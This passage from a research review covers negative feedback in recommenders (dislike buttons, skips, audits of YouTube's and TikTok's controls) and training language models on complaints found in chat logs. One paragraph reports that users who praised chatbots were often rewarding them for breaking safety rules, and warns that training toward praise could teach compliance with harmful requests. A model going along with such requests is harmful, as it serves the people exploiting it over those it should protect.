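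Mei and colleagues also used Pandora's data to compare skips with deliberate dislikes. For every thumbs-down there were 13 skips and four thumbs-up. Their model represents each kind of feedback as a list of numbers. On a scale where 1 means identical, the list for a skip had a similarity of 0.82 to the list for a thumbs-down and 0.16 to the list for a thumbs-up. The model therefore treats a skip much like a weaker or noisier thumbs-down. About a third of Pandora's users skip songs but never give a thumbs-up, so a model that uses only positive feedback cannot tailor recommendations to them. They tested all this on past data and did not report a live experiment.

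Chen and colleagues found another obstacle on the shopping site Taobao. A user's next dislike fell in the category she disliked most only 7% of the time, because Taobao had usually stopped showing her that category. Her next dislike depended largely on what the site showed her. Over the following week, 18% of her dislikes fell in that category and 48% in the four categories she disliked most. The researchers therefore trained a language model to predict a week of dislikes at once, and penalised it for naming products similar to those the user later responded to positively.

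When given 20 products that a user had seen on the same day, one of which she had disliked, the model identified the disliked product 69.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for the best earlier method and 5% for guessing. When the model had to name 20 products without a list to choose from, at least one matched a dislike from the next week only 4.4% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the best earlier method. These results also come from past data.

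Earlier models had struggled partly because likes outnumber dislikes. When the researchers gave one such model a user's purchases and clicks as well as her dislikes, it predicted her next dislike correctly about 45% less often than with the dislikes alone. Other teams avoid the problem by processing the two kinds of feedback separately, as Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) do in *Negative Feedback Really Matters*.

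Ivanova, Frolov and Vasilev (2025), in *Benefiting from Negative yet Informative Feedback by Contrasting Opposing Sequential Patterns*, trained one network on the items a user liked and another on those she didn't, with a shared description of each item. They also measured how often a recommender suggests items that the user turns out to dislike, which most studies leave out. The table shows their results for toys on Amazon.

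| Model | Next item in the top ten, when the user liked it | Next item in the top ten, when she didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything, without separating likes from dislikes | 12.8% | 17.0% |
| Trained on liked items only | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| Separate networks for likes and dislikes | 11.1% | 6.9% |

The ordinary model was best at finding toys people liked, but it was even better at finding toys they disliked. Ignoring the disliked toys removed most of those mistakes but lost some successes, and the separate networks then recovered some of the lost successes. On data from Kion, a film and television service, the separate networks did hardly better than ignoring the dislikes. The toy result depends on a broad definition of dislike. The median rating was five stars, and the researchers counted anything below the median as negative, so a four-star toy counted as disliked even though its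 owner may have been happy with it.

A model of dislikes can still generalise wrongly if its training data doesn't include the reasons for them. *When Top-ranked Recommendations Fail*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues, gives the example of a woman who enjoyed food videos but was upset by one of people barbecuing rabbits. Showing her fewer food videos would be a mistake. The researchers collected about 1,000 written reasons for dislikes on Tencent News and trained language models to recognise disturbing, offensive or dull videos.

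Their model found 81% of the videos that had drawn deliberate dislikes, but it was much worse at predicting skips. It predicted whether a user would abandon a video early with 61% accuracy. The published figures imply that users abandoned only about 30% of the test views, so always guessing that the user would keep watching would have been right about 70% of the time.

When Tencent used the system to remove videos that users were likely to reject, the fast-skip rate fell from 23.7% to 14.3% and the dislike rate from 0.61% to 0.35%. These changes are much larger than those at Google and Kuaishou. But the paper compares the behaviour of "selected users" over a few days with their own earlier behaviour, and doesn't mention random assignment. Without random assignment, a change in the news or in the choice of users could have caused much of the difference.

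### The people who hide everything

A count of hides can also mislead as a measure of dissatisfaction, because some Facebook users habitually hid posts to mark them as read rather than to reject them. When Facebook gave these users' hides less weight, they began seeing more posts from their friends and from pages they followed. Tas and Wang described this as an improvement for these users, but expected them to hide those posts too and warned page owners that the total number of hides on Facebook would rise.

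A small group of users can account for most of such a total. If 5% of users did 85% of the hiding, as Business Insider reported, the average member of that group hid more than 100 times as many posts as the average person outside it. A 2% fall in hides within the group would lower the total by 1.7%, and everyone else would have to hide over 11% less to have the same effect. The number of people who hide at least one post is less sensitive to extreme users, which is one reason to report it alongside the number of hides, as Kuaishou did for "reduce similar videos".

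### What a fall in hides can mean

Random assignment can establish that a new ranking caused a fall in hides, but not why hides fell. Suppose a feed shows 1,000 posts, of which 500 are unwanted, and users hide 2% of the unwanted posts, or 10. If a new ranking reduces the unwanted posts to 400, hides will fall to 8. They will also fall to 8 if the new ranking is no better but users lose faith in the button and hide only 1.6% of what they don't want. A better ranking could also look worse than it is, since people who see that the button works may start pressing it more.

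Dismissals may also fall because annoyed users leave. In Google's test of dislikes, the number of people who dismissed an item fell by 2.05%, while the number of viewers fell by 0.14%. Few people use such controls, so even this small loss of viewers could explain the whole fall in dismissals. If 5% of viewers normally dismiss something, a 2.05% fall in their number amounts to 0.10% of all viewers, which is less than the 0.14% who disappeared. The totals don't rule this out, but it's more likely that the feed improved, because otherwise most of the missing viewers would have to be people who dismiss things.

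People may also press a new button instead of an old one. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) describes a months-long test in the United States and Canada of small buttons that let people request changes to their feeds, which a language model carried out. The dislike rate fell by 2.74%. To check whether users were pressing the new buttons instead of "dislike", the researchers also tested the buttons without the rest of the system. Dislikes fell by only 0.13% in that test, so switching buttons is an unlikely explanation for the larger drop. The paper's counts of dislikes and dismissals include accidental presses.

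Surveys of both groups can help separate these explanations, as they did at Facebook, because someone who has stopped using a button can still say that a post wasted her time. Most published tests rely mainly on measures of use, and the company decides which to report. *NEXT* (2026), a test of a new video recommender at a service with about 100 million users, lists a 0.53% rise in watch time under user satisfaction. It uses negative feedback only as a safety check and reports no significant increase. Li and colleagues reported questionnaire answers for Kuaishou, but they also counted time in the app, watch time and the number of videos viewed as signs of a better experience. Companies also have little reason to publish experiments that failed.

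A feature's effect on use can reverse after a test ends, and companies usually test a feature for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. Facebook once removed some of its penalties for low-quality content, such as clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month they were more active than other users by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts viewed, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of the comparison group. Neither company was ranking on hides or skips in these cases, but a change that removes tempting, unwanted posts could also reduce use at first and increase it later, and a seven-day test like Kuaishou's would be too short to show the increase.

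## Independent audits of "not interested" and dislike buttons

Outsiders can press a platform's buttons and record what it recommends next, though they can't run A/B tests on its ranking. Two audits of YouTube did this within a few months of each other, with seemingly contradictory results. One found "not interested" the weakest of four controls, and the other found it the strongest.

### Mozilla's experiment with volunteers

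The larger audit is *Does this button work?* (2022) by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. It covered about 568 million videos that YouTube recommended to 22,722 volunteers over seven months. Each volunteer installed a browser extension, which for most of them added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video. Depending on the volunteer's randomly assigned group, the button sent YouTube a dislike, a "not interested" signal, a "don't recommend channel" signal or a request to remove the video from the watch history. In a placebo group it sent nothing, which let Mozilla estimate what people would have seen without complaining. A sixth group had no button.

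The researchers paired each rejected video with every video that YouTube later recommended to the same person. They called a pair a "bad recommendation" if the two videos were too similar. Twenty-four graduate students judged 44,434 pairs under a written policy, which counted videos as similar if, for example, they shared a subject or a political opinion. Mozilla also trained a language model on these judgments to cover the other pairs, but found it not quite accurate enough to measure subtle differences between groups, so the comparison of the buttons uses the pairs that the students judged.

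Compared with the placebo, "don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, removal from the watch history 29%, dislike 12% and "not interested" 11%. Tubefilter (2022), a news site about online video, gives the rates behind the 43% figure as 39% for the placebo group and 22% for the channel button. It describes these as shares of participants, but they are shares of checked pairs considered high-risk.

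Most recommendations have nothing to do with a rejected video. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* used a model to estimate that about 2.3% of the placebo group's pairs of rejected and recommended videos were bad recommendations. At that rate, someone who had rejected one video would find about 23 similar ones among the next 1,000 recommendations. If the buttons work equally well on all recommendations, the channel button would reduce those 23 to 13, while "not interested" would reduce them to about 20, a reduction few people would notice.

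The students judged whether two videos were alike, not whether the volunteer wanted the second one. Someone who rejects a list of horror films because she has already seen it might enjoy another list. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* concedes that a single press may not be a reason to suppress a whole topic. The Hill's *Dislike button has little impact on YouTube recommendations* reports a similar reply from YouTube. A spokeswoman said that viewers can block a video or a channel, but that the controls do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints because this could create echo chambers. In the statement quoted by 9to5Google, the company also complained that the audit ignored how YouTube's systems work.

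That reply doesn't fully cover the "don't recommend channel" button, which is supposed to stop recommendations from a particular channel. In the placebo group, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. The figure was about 0.1% among people whose button sent "don't recommend channel", so the control usually worked but not always. Some of these people may have gone back to the channel through a search, though Mozilla doubted that this explained every case.

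### Automated accounts that watched one topic

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used automated accounts instead of people. In August 2022, each account watched 40 videos on one topic: the alt-right (a white nationalist movement), antitheism, the American political left or the American political right. It then used one YouTube control up to 40 times. Five accounts tested each control on each topic. The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations on the homepage and the top ten beside a playing video before and after each stage.

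Watching the videos raised the topic's share of the homepage from 2–11% to 20–37%. Pressing "not interested" on recommended videos then removed 88% of the topic's recommendations on average. Antitheism's share, for example, fell from 42% to 2%. There was no such fall on accounts that only refreshed the page. Each of these percentages comes from only 50 recommendations, but the drop after pressing "not interested" was statistically significant for all four topics.

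"Don't recommend channel" also worked on all four topics, but less well than "Not interested". It removed nearly all videos from the blocked channels, but videos on the same topic kept appearing from other channels. "Not interested" reduced those too.

None of the controls significantly changed the recommendations beside a playing video. The researchers always took this measurement beside the same video, which was on the unwanted topic. An earlier audit reduced conspiracy videos in this position, but it took its final measurement beside a video debunking the conspiracy. Liu and colleagues conclude that these recommendations may depend more on the video playing than on the user's earlier actions.

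### Why the audits disagree

The table compares the two audits. Mozilla's figures are reductions relative to a placebo, and Liu and colleagues' figures are average reductions from before to after the button presses.

| Control | Similar videos prevented (Mozilla) | Topic removed from homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
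| Dislike | 12% | 45% for watched videos, 30% for recommended ones |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

The channel button did about equally well in both audits, although the two measures aren't strictly comparable. The results differed widely for "not interested" and for removal from the watch history. The difference for removal is fairly easy to explain, since an account that watched 40 videos and then made 40 deletions had erased nearly all of YouTube's data on its interest in the topic, while a volunteer who removed one video left the rest of her history in place.

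Neither the position of the recommendations nor the delay before measurement can account for the gap between 11% and 88% for "not interested". Mozilla counted recommendations beside playing videos, which hardly changed in the other audit, as well as those on the homepage. But it found the controls only slightly more effective on the homepage. Liu and colleagues checked the homepage straight after the last press, while Mozilla followed people for weeks or months. But the controls' effect did not change significantly over time.

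The channel button still came out best when Mozilla's researchers looked only at pairs of videos from different channels. Including pairs from the same channel might also seem to favour that button, because the videos most like a rejected one often come from the same channel.

Three differences remain. The automated accounts pressed "not interested" up to 40 times on one topic, while the volunteers who rejected anything averaged about five rejections over the whole study, possibly on unrelated subjects. The accounts also had almost no history except the 40 videos, so the presses only had to undo a day's viewing, and they never went back to the topic. Real people may have watched similar videos for years and may keep watching them. Finally, the volunteer study counted videos resembling a particular rejected video, while the automated study counted a whole topic. This makes the 88% more surprising,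 since a topic should be harder to remove than a few close matches.

Neither team varied the number of presses while keeping the viewing history the same, so the data can't separate the effects of repetition and history. Liu and colleagues also point out that Mozilla's volunteers could use YouTube's own buttons during the experiment. If people in the placebo group did so, the comparison between the groups would understate the buttons' effect.

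Users' ratings match Mozilla's ranking better. Liu and colleagues asked American adults who used YouTube to rate each control they had tried from 1 to 5 for effectiveness. The channel button scored 4.1 and "not interested" 3.4. The gap may exist because "not interested" needs many presses and most people give it only a few. But users may also rate the channel button higher because they can more easily see whether a channel has gone than whether a topic has become rarer.

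YouTube's defence is true of the single presses that Mozilla mostly tested. It is harder to reconcile with the results from the automated accounts, where persistent use of "not interested" nearly filtered out a topic.

### Cloned accounts on TikTok

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, compared an active signal with a passive one on TikTok. They trained an account to show interest in a topic, then copied its viewing history to new accounts by replaying the messages that the app sends to TikTok. Because the copies started out alike, later differences in their feeds came mainly from what each account did next.

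In the first experiment, some copied accounts kept watching cooking videos, others skipped them within two seconds, and others marked them "not interested". Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that pressed the button. Compared with watching, skipping cut the share of cooking videos by 47.5%, and pressing the button cut it by 84.4%, to about the level of an account with no interests.

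The researchers ran 15 further tests, five each on cooking, fitness and sports betting. The button worked better than skipping in ten of them and about equally well in the other five. The accounts that pressed the button in these tests had first watched the video, which is normally a sign of interest, so the press had to outweigh the viewing. A user who pressed it straight away might get a stronger response.

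In the last stage, some accounts stopped rejecting the topic and began watching it again. The topic returned in 11 of 15 tests for accounts that had skipped, and in 5 of 15 for those that had used the button. Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* (2026), the university's own account of the study, warns that unwanted topics may return within minutes once a user stops pressing the button. But these accounts also watched every video on the topic, and a recommender that ignored this would not serve users who had changed their minds. Users who watch on impulse what they have asked not to see would send TikTok the same signals.

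Audits that use automated accounts also don't fully show how platforms treat people. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits after three years and got substantially different results. The researchers requested the data that TikTok held on their accounts and found that the recommender may have disregarded some of the accounts' deliberate actions. Such an audit can therefore make a control look weaker than it is for real users. TikTok clearly did respond to the accounts that Kaplan and colleagues used, but they too caution that real users may see different effects. They add that a control can have a statistically significant effect and still disappoint users. Even after the 84.4% reduction, nearly one video in 20 was about cooking.

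### How few people press the buttons

People can't provide training data through a control they don't know about. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, weighted to represent American adults who use YouTube, 44% did not know about "not interested" and 65% did not know about "don't recommend channel". Nearly everyone knew about the dislike button. Among people who knew about "not interested" and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it to deal with them. If everyone gets unwanted recommendations at some point, these figures imply that a little under half of adult users had ever pressed "not interested".

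This is compatible with the figure of a few percent of active users that platforms reported in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, because many people who have pressed a button once don't press it regularly.

De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, used a month of data from 27,000 Kuaishou users to measure how often people press such buttons. About 29% of the users flagged at least one video, by asking the app not to recommend it or by reporting it. Of these users, 60% flagged fewer than one in 1,000 of the videos they saw, and 96% flagged fewer than one in 100. The median user in this group watched 4,623 videos that month, so a rate below one in 1,000 would mean at most four flags. Across all users, only about 12% flagged one video in 1,000 or more.

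These rare presses contain information that viewing time does not. Flagged videos had much the same distribution of viewing times as the rest, with many barely watched and others watched to the end. A recommender that relied on quick exits alone would miss unwanted videos that people sat through.

Many people may want what a control offers even if few use it. The workshop review cites an internal Meta document about hiding the number of likes on posts. When users had to turn the setting on, 0.72% did so, but when it was on by default, 35% left it on. True demand probably lies between the two, since many people never change a default setting.

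The effort of pressing a button also affects how often people use it. YouTube's own controls take at least two clicks from a recommendation, while the button in the browser extension took one. Mozilla found that people with the extra button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, against 37 for people without it. The difference was not statistically significant, because a few people pressed far more than others. When the researchers left out anyone who had given more than 50 pieces of feedback, the rates fell to 50 and 23, and the difference became significant. Excluding people by the behaviour under study is a little risky, but the ratio hardly changed. Only about a third of the volunteers with the extra button ever used it, although they had installed software designed for that purpose.

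### When complaints seem to change nothing

Mozilla's *‘Nothing changed’* reports a survey of 2,757 people who had installed the extension. Among those who had used YouTube's controls, 39.3% thought their recommendations had not changed at all, 27.6% thought they had changed, and 23.0% described mixed results. These people had joined a project about regrettable recommendations, so they were probably less satisfied than most users. Some may also have missed a real but small effect. But people who believe a button does nothing have little reason to press it again, even if they are wrong.

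Many respondents had turned to other tactics, such as logging out, watching in a private window or opening a second account. The responses included 224 mentions of deliberately avoiding or ignoring videos. Some people avoided videos they wanted to see because they feared that one click would bring many similar ones. One had stayed away from interesting subjects because YouTube was already recommending them too heavily. In the log, this avoidance looks the same as lack of interest. The signals seemed passive but were deliberate attempts to influence the recommender, and some misrepresented what people wanted to watch.

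The survey by Liu and colleagues gives some evidence that people favour controls they think will work. Among people who had received unwanted recommendations and knew about the dislike button, only 38% had used it in response, and those who had tried it rated it 2.5 out of 5. For the channel button, the figures were 81% and 4.1. But only 54% of those who knew they could delete videos from their history had done so, despite a rating of 3.8, perhaps because it takes more steps. The evidence is weak because it covers only four controls, which also differ in purpose and convenience.

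If people do give up, the damage to the training data could be uneven. Suppose users at first press "not interested" on 2% of the cooking videos they don't want and 2% of the political ones. The service responds well to complaints about cooking but hardly at all to those about politics, and after a few months users press the button on only 0.5% of unwanted political videos. A model trained on the recent log would predict that an unwanted political video is a quarter as likely to get a press as an equally unwanted cooking video. With the weight of −43.2 that X published in August 2026, the cooking video would lose 0.86 points and the political one 0.22. The service would then show more political videos, giving users more reason to think the button was broken.

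Complaints can also increase when a platform responds poorly to them. Someone who keeps seeing a topic after rejecting it may reject it again every day. One of Mozilla's respondents called this "an ongoing battle". De Toni and colleagues found that about 8% of the Kuaishou users they studied were shown a video again after flagging it. A large number of complaints about a topic may therefore come from a few persistent people whose earlier complaints repeatedly failed, while everyone else has stopped trying.

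Mozilla's design could test which effect is stronger, because some volunteers had a button that secretly did nothing while others had one that sent a real signal. If the placebo group stopped pressing sooner, that would be direct evidence that unanswered complaints discourage new ones. A platform could run the same comparison without a placebo by recording how much similar content the user saw in the week after each press. Developers could then give less weight to a lack of complaints from people whose earlier complaints had changed nothing.

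## Training language models on complaints found in chat logs

Chatbot users can complain without finding a button by typing "that's wrong" as their next message, which the service stores with the rest of the conversation. Researchers can study these messages without special recording equipment, unlike the mouse and eye movements that Chang and colleagues collected. Most researchers who study them search two public collections of about a million conversations each. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where people try out and compare chatbots. WildChat comes from people who got free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for sharing their chats.

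### Finding complaints in a transcript

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) began this line of work with *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, which sorts feedback in chats into five kinds, four of them negative. One of the researchers read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, excluded those that were offensive or not in English, and found 101 cases of feedback in the remaining 223.

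| Kind of message | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Points out an error and corrects it | "No, it was 1989" | 18 |
| Points out an error without correcting it | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Praises or thanks the chatbot | "Thank you!" | 9 |

About a third of the conversations contained at least one case of feedback. A second person labelled 68 of them, and the two labellers agreed fairly well on which messages were feedback (0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). Some categories are weaker evidence of dissatisfaction than others, since someone who asks "Are you sure?" may have received a good answer and want to check it.

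To search the whole collection, the researchers gave these definitions to Mixtral, an open language model, and asked it to copy out each passage of feedback and classify it. A script then discarded any passage that did not appear in the user's messages. In the conversations a person had already labelled, Mixtral picked out 134 passages, of which 58 were correct (43% precision), and it found 58% of the feedback. Some of its mistakes were debatable. One user asked a chatbot how it worked and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral called this a request for clarification, while the human reader considered it a new question.

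The definitions were essential. When the researchers left them out and prompted Mixtral to find passages that showed how satisfied the user was, it returned 693, none of which matched the human labels. It often selected the user's original request, which comes before any answer the user could judge.

With the definitions, Mixtral extracted 173,859 examples from the full collection. If its precision was the same there, only about 75,000 of them were real feedback.

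Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled conversations more thoroughly, classifying every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. In long conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback. That share is a poor estimate of how often chatbots fail, because the LMSYS conversations were all ones in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. Satisfied users also presumably leave early, so long conversations will include a large share of those that went badly.

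Agreement between two of the researchers was 0.70 on whether a message was feedback and 0.60 on its kind. They then wrote a new prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, with worked examples. It beat the earlier prompt, but on whole conversations it found only 36% of the feedback, and only 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. A breakdown in the appendix puts its precision on negative feedback at only 30%. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the paper reports higher accuracy for sorting messages into three groups (55%) than for the easier task of sorting them into two (42%). But they all suggest that a dataset built this way contains many false complaints and misses many real ones.

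Estimates of how common complaints are also depend on the definition. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used WildFeedback, a dataset drawn from WildChat. The dataset's creators had GPT-4 learn the signs of satisfaction from conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, then look for those signs in other conversations. Of 88,920 conversations, 12% contained dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counted messages rather than conversations and used a looser category, in which the user tries again and adds some feedback. In WildChat, 26.5% of user messages fitted this category, while 1.25% expressed praise. The category includes requests such as "Could you provide more details?", which may come from a user who liked the answer so far.

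All these counts show more complaints than praise. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest this is because users can get a better answer by correcting a chatbot but not by thanking it. Silence is as hard to interpret in chat logs as on a feed. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a satisfied user may not even copy the answer.

### When the prompt is the problem

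A complaint may result from a bad prompt rather than a bad answer. Liu and colleagues scored prompts on seven criteria, including whether they were specific and described a real task. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, random prompts averaged 0.31, prompts that led to complaints 0.23, and prompts that led to praise 0.18. In WildChat, all three groups scored between 0.31 and 0.33. Complaints were therefore associated with poorer prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M, where people test chatbots, but not in WildChat, where people use one for everyday tasks.

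Praised answers scored low because many of the users who gave praise were trying to get the chatbot to break its safety rules and encouraged it when it complied. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Training a model towards praised answers could therefore teach it to go along with harmful requests, which is partly why Liu and colleagues concentrated on complaints. They also checked whether people mostly complain when a chatbot refuses to answer. Refusals made up less than 3% of answers and were about as common before praise as before complaints.

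Even a fair complaint may apply to only one person. Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe, gets one with bacon, and says it should be vegan. A developer who trains a shared model on this complaint would push everyone's pasta recipes towards vegan ones. Don-Yehiya's team returned to the subject in 2026 and used a language model to select the complaints that should apply to every user who asks the same question. It selected only 48%. A human reader who checked 165 of these decisions agreed with 86%.

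### One complaint as a mark and as a pair

Suppose a user asks when the Berlin Wall fell, the chatbot answers "9 November 1988", and she replies, "No, it was 1989." A developer can record only that the answer was bad, or also use her correction.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, devised a way to train on single good or bad marks. The initials stand for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after two psychologists who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The method first measures how much training has changed the probability of an answer:

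r = log(probability under the trained model / probability under the original model)

If the answer is now more probable than at the start, r is positive. The method compares r with a reference point, z, which estimates how far the model's answers have shifted in general. Written for one example at a time, as in *SLIME* (2026), a later paper on preference training, the loss is

loss for a bad answer = λ_U × sigmoid(β × (r − z))

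loss for a good answer = λ_D × (1 − sigmoid(β × (r − z)))

Training lowers the loss by making bad answers less likely and good ones more likely, relative to the general shift. The constant β, often 0.1, controls how quickly the loss levels off, and the two λ weights set how much bad and good marks count.

Before training, r and z are both 0, so with λ_U = 1 the wrong date has a loss of 0.5. If training makes that answer 100 times less probable and z stays at 0, r falls to −4.6 and the loss to 0.39. But the bad mark doesn't show which date is right, so it fixes the error only when the model's second choice is correct. Suppose the model originally gave the wrong date, 1988, a probability of 60%, 1989 30% and 1990 10%. If training cuts 1988 to 20% and the other two years gain the difference in proportion to their original probabilities, 1989 rises to 60% and becomes the most likely answer. If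 the model had instead given 1989 10% and 1990 30%, the same training would make 1990 the most likely answer.

Using the correction, the developer can make a pair, with "9 November 1989" as the preferred answer A and "9 November 1988" as the rejected answer B. Direct preference optimisation then uses the loss

loss = −log sigmoid(β × (r_A − r_B))

The loss starts at 0.69. If training doubles the probability of A and cuts that of B to a third, r_A − r_B rises to 1.8, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.61. Both answers begin with "9 November", so those words affect r_A and r_B equally and cancel out, leaving only the year to affect the loss. Training on the bad mark, by contrast, also lowers the probability of the correct day and month.

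However, the pair depends more on the user being right. If she had wrongly replied "No, it was 1990", marking 1988 as bad would still be correct, but training on the pair would teach the model another wrong date.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether models can learn from answers marked individually as good or bad instead of from ranked pairs. They split preference pairs into such marks and used them to train models of 1 to 30 billion parameters with a method called KTO, which did as well as or better than direct preference optimisation. In one test they kept only one answer to each prompt, which removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 rated the answers of the model trained on the rest above a set of reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for the model trained on full pairs, a difference within the margin of error. These results show that the data's format isn't a serious obstacle,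 but the marks still came from judgments that people or models had given on request.

Real complaints are less balanced and less reliable. KTO can compensate for the imbalance by weighting good and bad marks differently. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making the total weight of the good marks 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. With 12% bad and 5% good marks, as in WildFeedback, each good mark would count 2.4 to 3.6 times as much as a bad one. KTO also has some protection against errors, because a stray bad mark has little effect on an answer that training has already made much more probable. The same property can also leave a correct complaint with little effect if it is hard to learn from.

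Don-Yehiya and colleagues first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on answers that users had praised. GPT-4 preferred its answers to the original model's 78% of the time, and 79% of the time after they used KTO to add the complaints they had extracted. But fine-tuning on randomly chosen chats achieved 75%. The original model had never learned to hold a conversation, and almost any chats would have taught it to.

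### Whether it helps to know what the complaint said

Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether a model learns more from what a complaint says than from the fact that someone complained. They took 20,000 conversations with complaints from each collection and had GPT-4o-mini answer each original prompt twice, once seeing only the prompt and once also seeing the complaint and the original answer the user had complained about. They then trained two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate each set of answers. For comparison, they also used new answers to randomly chosen prompts.

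The researchers used two tests, both scored by GPT-4. MTBench has 80 short questions written for the test, each with one follow-up. WildBench has harder questions from real users, with prompts about five times as long, and the researchers used 500 of its questions. The table shows the results of training on WildChat. Higher scores are better.

| Training data | MTBench, Vicuna | MTBench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
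|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praised and criticised answers, with KTO | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that also used the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best scores on MTBench. On WildBench, it gave Mistral a score 20 points lower than training on new answers to the same prompts did, and left Vicuna worse than before training. The differences were smaller for models trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M. Vicuna again improved on MTBench and Mistral did not, and both got worse on WildBench. Complaints also didn't help choose training prompts, since random prompts did as well or better on WildBench.

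Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench users tend to state exactly what they want, and that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes instead of following instructions. This is plausible because the model is trained to answer the request for a pasta recipe with a vegan one, without being shown the message in which the user asked for that. Adding something that people often want may improve the answer to a short, vague question, but it departs from the instructions when the question is long and precise.

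Another of their experiments, in which a reward model compared the two kinds of new answer, fits this explanation. When the model was given the complaint, it preferred the answer that used the complaint in 48% of comparisons on LMSYS-Chat-1M and 44% on WildChat. When it was given only the original prompt, those shares fell to 19% and 9%. Without the complaint, an answer written to satisfy it looked like a poor response to the user's original question.

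Detection errors may have added to the damage. If GPT-4o-mini mistakes a new request for a complaint, it will rewrite the old answer to satisfy an unrelated message. This would affect answers written with the complaint much more than those written from the prompt alone.

### Using the complaint only to mark what to avoid

DRIFT, the method developed by Wang and colleagues, depends less on what the user wrote. The answer that drew the complaint becomes B, the rejected answer, and the model in training writes A, the preferred one. It works in rounds:

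1. The developer takes conversations that contain a complaint and keeps the prompt and the failed answer.
2. The current model reads the conversation, including the complaint, and writes a better answer.
3. Training raises the probability of the new answer and lowers that of the failed one, using the same loss as for the corrected date.
4. The updated model writes new preferred answers for the next round, while the rejected answers stay the same.

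Before the first round, the researchers gave the model initial training on 491 conversations in which a revised answer satisfied a previously dissatisfied user.

Wang and colleagues chose this design because a model that writes both answers tends to produce two similar ones as it improves, which leaves little difference to learn from. A real failure stays different from what the model would write. They prove that training on such pairs keeps improving the model, but the proof assumes that the new answers are better often enough, which only experiments can establish.

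The DRIFT paper compares its method with two others on the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. SPIN does the reverse of DRIFT, training the model to prefer a real answer that satisfied the user over the model's own answer. In iterative DPO, the model writes both answers, but sees the complaint only when it writes the preferred one. The table shows scores after two rounds. In AlpacaEval, a language model compares the answers with those of a reference model.

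| Training | WildBench, 7B | WildBench, 14B | AlpacaEval wins, 7B | AlpacaEval wins, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 55.1 | 37.7% | 36.7% |
| SPIN, about 4,000 examples | 37.9 | 44.0 | 20.6% | 18.6% |
| Iterative DPO, about 4,000 examples | 48.9 | 56.6 | 41.2% | 48.3% |
| DRIFT, about 4,000 complaints | 51.1 | 57.6 | 43.8% | 46.8% |
| DRIFT, about 11,000 complaints | 51.7 | 58.3 | 46.6% | 45.3% |
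| DRIFT, GPT-4's preference labels | 50.3 | 59.3 | 40.5% | 48.9% |

DRIFT improved both models on both tests, although iterative DPO beat it on AlpacaEval for the larger model when each method used 4,000 examples. Some of the gain on AlpacaEval came from writing longer answers. Training on all the complaints raised the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate by 9 points, but by only 3 on the version of the test that corrects for length. The larger model's corrected gain was 1.4 points. The researchers found no clear rise in toxic answers or in successful attempts to get around the models' safety rules.

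SPIN's collapse suggests another explanation for DRIFT's success. The answers in WildChat came from older ChatGPT models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scores only 30 on WildBench, well below either Qwen model before training. SPIN therefore taught the models to prefer an older system's answers to their own. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) reports similar damage from training a small Qwen model to imitate the WildFeedback answers, which cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. DRIFT trains a model away from the older answers, which might help even if nobody had complained about them. Using answers from conversations without complaints as the rejected examples would test this, but Wang and colleagues don't report such a test.

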